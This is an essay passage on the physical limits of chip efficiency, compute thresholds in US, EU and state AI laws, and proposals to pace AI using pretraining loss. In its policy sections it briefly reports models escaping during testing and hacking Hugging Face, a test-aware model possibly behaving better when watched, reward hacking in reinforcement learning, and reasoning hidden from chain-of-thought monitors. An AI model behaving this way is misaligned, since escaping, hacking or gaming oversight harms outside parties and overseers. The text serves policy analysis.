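where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The bound matters because ordinary logic discards information all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the output does not reveal which pair went in.

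An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation uses about 250 million times the minimum energy for a single bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because an operation involves many bits and a practical chip also uses energy in other ways.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far the present technology could go. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all current chips. They add up two costs for a simple 4-bit operation:

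- **Switching transistors.** A switch takes 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules, 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound, because a bit held with less energy would be unreliable. Each operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches. The middle values give 5 × 10^−17 joules.
- **Charging wires.** Each switch also charges at least one wire, at a cost proportional to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. The middle values are about 50 nanometres and a quarter of a volt, compared with about 240 nanometres and 0.7 volts today. They also give roughly 5 × 10^−17 joules.

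The sum implies about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew every input at random from its range many times and got a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10^15, because a high value for either cost dominates the total. (They put Landauer's bound at 4 × 10^−21 joules, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but their ranges are so wide that this hardly matters.)

To compare this with the H100, they assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of 5 either way, so the true ratio could easily be 40 or 1,000.

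If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, they will reach the central estimate in about 2038, 16 years after the H100's release. If their efficiency instead doubles every 2.7 years, the slower rate that Ho and colleagues cite for graphics chips, they will reach it in 2043. Spending and factories are likely to slow growth a decade or so before either date.

The efficiency limit also caps price-performance. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity it uses in five years at about $3,000. If chips became free, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computing. If they also became 207 times as efficient, it would buy about 2,300 times as much, the most possible with present transistor technology and constant electricity prices. Improvement of 1.37× a year would reach this cap by about 2048. Cotra's model let price-performance rise a millionfold from its 2020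 level, to more than 20 times this cap.

### Other kinds of computer

Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes several technologies that might exceed it, including analog circuits, circuits that compute with light or electron spin, and chips that calculate inside their memory.

Reversible computing is the most important exclusion for Landauer's bound, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so in principle it can avoid using that energy. It could also recover most of the electrical energy stored in its transistors and wires, which ordinary chips turn into heat at every switch. Engineers would have to redesign the chips substantially, and such circuits save energy by switching slowly, so a developer would need more of them to do the same work in the same time. Electricity costs about a tenth as much as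 the hardware, so buying more chips to save electricity is a poor trade today. It would become attractive if chips became so cheap that electricity made up most of the cost.

Some alternatives are closer to use. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* lists chips that rely on fast on-chip memory, chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, and chips hard-wired for particular calculations. It argues that these designs have different bottlenecks, so forecasters can no longer rely on a single trend line for compute. Most of these designs still use ordinary transistors, so they could bring computing near the CMOS limit sooner but would not raise that limit much.

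The ultimate physical limits are much further away. According to Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, quantum mechanics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, but its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. These limits therefore leave plenty of room for Kurzweil's expected successor to the integrated circuit.

### Projecting several decades ahead

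Long-term projections of computing have often been wrong when they extended a short burst of growth. An energy seminar at the University of Oxford (2025) cited forecasts from around 2000 that computers could soon use half of all US electricity, and forecasts from the late 2010s that growing data traffic could use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025. Data centres used under 2% that year. The seminar recommended planning for a range of scenarios instead of one number.

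Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to past price-performance to allow for an eventual end to growth. The median curve still had about 20 orders of magnitude of growth left, and 95% of the curves had at least five. Both figures are far above the factor of 2,300 that present transistors allow, so growth on that scale would require something to replace them. Data from the steep part of an S-curve contain little information about where it will flatten.

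The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI has measured both slower and faster rates for price-performance, and over 25 years the gap between them compounds to a factor of about 20.

A long projection is more reliable when it rules something out. If the largest training run of 2030 uses 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI considers feasible, and growth continues at 4.5× a year, a single run in 2050 would use about 2 × 10^42 FLOP. Even at the CMOS efficiency limit, that would take tens of millions of times the electricity the world now generates in a year. Growth at 1.41× a year would instead lead to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP in 2050, which at the same efficiency would take roughly 190 TWh, or 0.6% of the world's electricity in 2030. A run of that size is physically possible, and an economy growing at its usual pace could pay for it. The projection provides no evidence about whether such a run would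 produce general AI.

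## 2023 to 2026: how law uses and prepares for growing compute

In 2010 McGinnis thought AI research was too cheap and too scattered for governments to control. Training compute has since grown so much that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and their data centres are hard to hide. In 2023, lawmakers began to use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

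### The thresholds

| Law | Threshold, in operations | Main duties | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training runs, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | 10^25 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | European Commission |
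| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | State legislature |

When President Biden signed the executive order, no known model had reached its threshold of 10^26 operations, and GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences, because even a much smaller model of this kind might help somebody design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first known model above 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3, came out a month later, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

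The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users or does well on benchmarks. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The law lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it.

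California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Only frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework, but smaller frontier developers still have to report on new models and incidents. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

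New York's law also applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

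### How growth wears down a fixed number

At the long-run rate of 4.3× a year, the training compute of notable models grows tenfold in 19 months. If a law's threshold covers only the largest model on the day it passes, then 19 months later it will cover every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at that time. After just over three years, it will cover every model with at least a hundredth. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is already 94 times the EU's threshold.

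Epoch AI forecast how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. It first projected the compute of each year's largest training run from spending, hardware prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models' compute, relative to the largest run, would be distributed much as it had been since 2010, and counted the models above the threshold. Its three scenarios differ in how much developers spend, how many notable models they release and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest.

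| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the number of models past the threshold doubles every year from 2027 to 2030. Even if spending levels off, dozens of models pass it, because other developers keep reaching levels the leader reached earlier.

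These counts include only publicly known, notable models, so a regulator could face many more. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later variants as one entry. DeepSeek-V3, for example, shares an entry with DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from V3. The count would be higher under a law that treats each variant as a new model.

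In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) made a similar forecast for the end of 2028. They expected 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, both with 90% confidence. They also forecast how many new models each year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. They expected this number to hardly grow, with a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

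Falling prices will eventually bring much smaller organisations over the compute thresholds too. At the H100 prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $53 million in chip time. If price-performance improves by 1.32× to 1.49× a year, the same computation will cost $5 million between 2031 and 2033, which a large university project could afford. A revenue condition like California's would spare the university most of the duties, whereas the EU could spare it only by raising the threshold or accepting its argument that the model is harmless.

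### Frontier models below the threshold

A fixed threshold can also be too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, wrote that "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also quotes McCandlish as saying that in many cases they used "considerably less", and reports McCandlish's confirmation that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

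The statement covers most released models but no unreleased ones. In the same discussion, Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for earlier Opus models and now thought the true figure might be about a quarter of that, which shows how far off outside estimates can be when a developer doesn't publish its compute figures.

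The change was smaller for Anthropic than it might seem. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. But it said future models would be much bigger, according to the note Willison reproduces on his blog.

Anthropic probably had 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, enough to perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days at 40% utilisation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the explanation given by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, while huge amounts of compute go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP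 in a single run.

If one of these models took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would fall under the EU's rules, which start at 10^25 FLOP. The revoked US order would not have covered it, and neither would California's or New York's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic probably still counts as a large developer in California, since a single model above the threshold is enough. But the duty to report on a new model before release applies only to frontier models, as do most of the incident rules, so Anthropic could release this one without that report.

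The answer could also depend on how the developer counts compute. If McCandlish's figure excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, some of the same models would have higher totals under the European Commission's rules, which include it.

Better algorithms will make this problem worse. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025 will take 1.1 × 10^25 at the start of 2027 and under 4 × 10^24 a year later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Legislators would have to raise the threshold about fourfold every year to cover only the leading models, but cut it to a third every year to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability. No single threshold can do both, though the one in the 2023 order could serve both aims at the time because only the leading models could have had the dangerous abilities.

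IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the lower threshold would offset about two years of that progress.

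During testing in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, and Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, regards the choice of a narrower law as a mistake.

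Even with a lower compute threshold, SB 53 might not count a website break-in as a critical incident. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and otherwise mainly covers models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

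Compute monitoring between countries faces the same difficulty. Some treaty proposals would let developers share better algorithms openly, assuming that inspectors can watch every data centre large enough to use them for a dangerous model. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s, roughly one in 550 of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, and 50 megawatts of power for 100 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs only 2,900 chips and 5 megawatts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that matching the original Fable 5 might still take around 10^26 FLOP with the latest methods.

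### Choosing a trigger

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for using compute thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, which shares its title with the later study for the European Commission. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run begins, and an outsider can check the figure against the number of chips and the time they ran. Neither is true of most other measures. A high threshold also spares the many small developers whose models are unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Tests and risk assessments would then determine which precautions a developer has to take.

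Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. Small models regularly overtake much larger ones. For example, she noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B soon outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon's training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama's 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. She recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

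Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the compute threshold and add other measures, so the two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly over whether a rough filter does more good than harm. A developer whose harmless model is caught loses some time on paperwork and tests, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, it might never be examined by anyone outside the company. In 2024 a defender of compute thresholds could reply that the most capable models were also the most expensive to train, but Anthropic's statement weakens this reply considerably.

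The alternatives have problems of their own. The table applies five designs to four cases, of which only the first is a real model.

| Model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over a tenth of the largest known run | Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Fails a capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| A large company's frontier model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Missed | Covered | Missed | Missed | Probably covered |
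| A start-up's frontier model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed | Probably covered |
| A university's model in 2033, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed | Depends on the test |

**Indexing to the frontier** keeps the number of regulated models steady, as Kumar and Manning found. It suits a regulator with a fixed staff who wants to examine the newest models. But a threshold at a tenth of the estimate for Astra would be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly the same as the state threshold, so it would miss the same Claude models. As the frontier rises, older models would also drop out of oversight even though they are no less dangerous than before. Indexing also requires knowing the size of the largest training run, and about half of notable models have no published compute figure.

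**Letting a regulator set the compute threshold** avoids the need for a new law each time it changes. The US order gave this power to the Secretary of Commerce and the AI Act gives it to the Commission, while California's department can only recommend changes. The regulator still has to collect evidence, consult and resist lobbying. If a revision takes two years, the compute used to train frontier models will have grown more than 18-fold at the long-run rate. Developers also face more uncertainty, since a model they planned as unregulated may fall under the rules by the time they finish it.

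A revenue condition is easy to check from accounts and doesn't depend on how the developer trained its models. It also places the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. But revenue comes after capability, so a well-funded start-up, or a government laboratory that sells nothing, could train a frontier model while earning less than $500 million. Used alone, the condition would also cover large companies that do nothing risky, so the states combine it with a compute threshold. Because both conditions must be met, large companies' efficient models are still exempt if they fall below the compute threshold. Applying the revenue test to everyone who develops general-purpose models, with a much lower compute threshold to exclude trivial ones, would cover most of these efficient models. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers is a step in this direction.

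**Tested capability** is the measure closest to what legislators worry about. A test can directly measure whether a model can break into computer systems, however much compute was used to train it. But tests happen after training, when a thief could already steal the model and the developer may already be using it internally. Test questions also become too easy as models improve, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Someone must still choose which of the thousands of models to test, and Heim and Koessler propose training compute as the first filter.

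### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

OpenAI and Anthropic have also looked for a better metric than compute to use in slowing AI development. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports his belief that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In July he had signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development.

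Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed in November that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token before reinforcement learning begins. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of equally likely choices:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own computer code, which it keeps out of their training data. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, the unreleased model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 2.1 equally likely options.

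Loss improves with better algorithms as well as more chips, so it reflects progress that a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought loss was much better than compute alone for this reason, but wasn't sure it was the right measure for pacing. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also argued that loss does not reach a maximum as benchmark scores do, and that it can give warning of new abilities before anyone has thought to test for them.

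Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes down before answering. A second limit would follow with its own milestone. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

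OpenAI may soon reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Starting from 0.761 in November 2026, loss would reach 0.70 in April 2027 and 0.68 at the end of May at the new rate. At the old rate, it would reach 0.70 in the summer of 2029 and 0.68 a year later. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, but the unreleased model has already covered nearly half of the distance to 0.70.

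A limit would first need a common scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has an average loss of 0.8, while one that splits it into 400 has an average of 0.5 and looks far more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Developers would also have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

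Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own losses, which are not comparable with OpenAI's. They fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and agreed that people must keep overseeing AI that improves itself. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail.

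First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models show how large that gain can be. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Conversely, METR's analysis suggests that OpenAI's loss began to fall 4 to 10 times as fast in 2026, but capability scores did not rise nearly that much faster.

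Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without harming the finished model, either by changing how they reduce the learning rate near the end of training or by adding a second training objective. Customers never see the loss and don't pay for it. But a developer who wants to lower a capability score has to sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie.

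His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe. Developers would have a reason to take a smaller base model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models that went through similar later training, misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better only when it knew it was being tested.

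OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, leaving less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. I find his first objection by far the most convincing of the three because it relies on existing models and would hold even if every developer were honest. The third depends on a comparison of only four models.

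Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that research people still oversee. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies to check the results. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted this arrangement. Companies might also have to wait some days before using a new internal model for capabilities research, so that evaluators have time to test it.

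On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At 4.3× a year, frontier training compute grows by about 18% in six weeks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a company can also use the time to find better training methods. In that case, a pause in pretraining delays the next model by less than the length of the pause and may make the model stronger.

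### Preparing early or waiting

Thresholds and speed limits both need an institution to enforce them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that governments should build such institutions before general AI arrives, because events may move too fast afterwards.

Their argument starts from two growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year. The amount of research that AI systems could do grows much faster:

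1. Models become about 10 times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability.
2. The computing power available to run them grows about 2.5× a year.
3. Together, these let developers run 25 times as many equally capable AI systems each year.

This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research. But if AI one day contributes as much as all human researchers together, a year later it would contribute 25 times as much, and the combined contribution of humans and AI would have grown 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They expect slower gains in fields that need expensive experiments, such as drug development.

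If events sped up, institutions would not speed up to match. Had the events of the last century happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Rules also require some delays. In 2020, US regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

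MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI far more capable than people could solve some of these problems when they arise, much as McGinnis hoped that AI would help governments keep up with technology. But they argue that this help may come too late for others. Some dangers, such as new weapons, may arrive first, and some opportunities close early. For example, countries and companies are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up ahead, because the winner will have little reason to agree afterwards. Early work can also affect how soon trustworthy AI advice becomes available and who gets to use it. Their proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI.

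The argument depends on AI research effort continuing to grow at 25× a year after it matches human research effort. If a shortage of chips for experiments holds back progress, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, the change would be slower and institutions would have more time to react.

The case for waiting is that early rules tend to be wrong and hard to remove. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may lock in policies that don't work, while those that act too late leave people exposed. The 10^26 threshold is a fair example. Federal officials chose it in 2023, when no model came near it, and President Trump revoked their order before any known model had crossed it. California and New York copied the number anyway, and within a year of California's law taking effect, the threshold failed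 to cover some frontier models. If general AI is still decades away, rules written around today's training methods could be useless by then.

But a government that waits will still need years to act once it decides to. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. At its long-run growth rate, training compute increases more than 500-fold in that time. The 2021 proposal contained no compute threshold, because lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

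The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a way to do some of both. Companies design their own precautions and must disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies develop the ability to check that evidence. The state commits to few technical details, and later laws can build on what it learns. This answers the main worry about acting early, but it works only if the reports cover the models that matter, which depends on the threshold. The report also warns that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. The timing is tight because the state's first annual review of its definitions is due in 2027, the year Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in how to train AI models.
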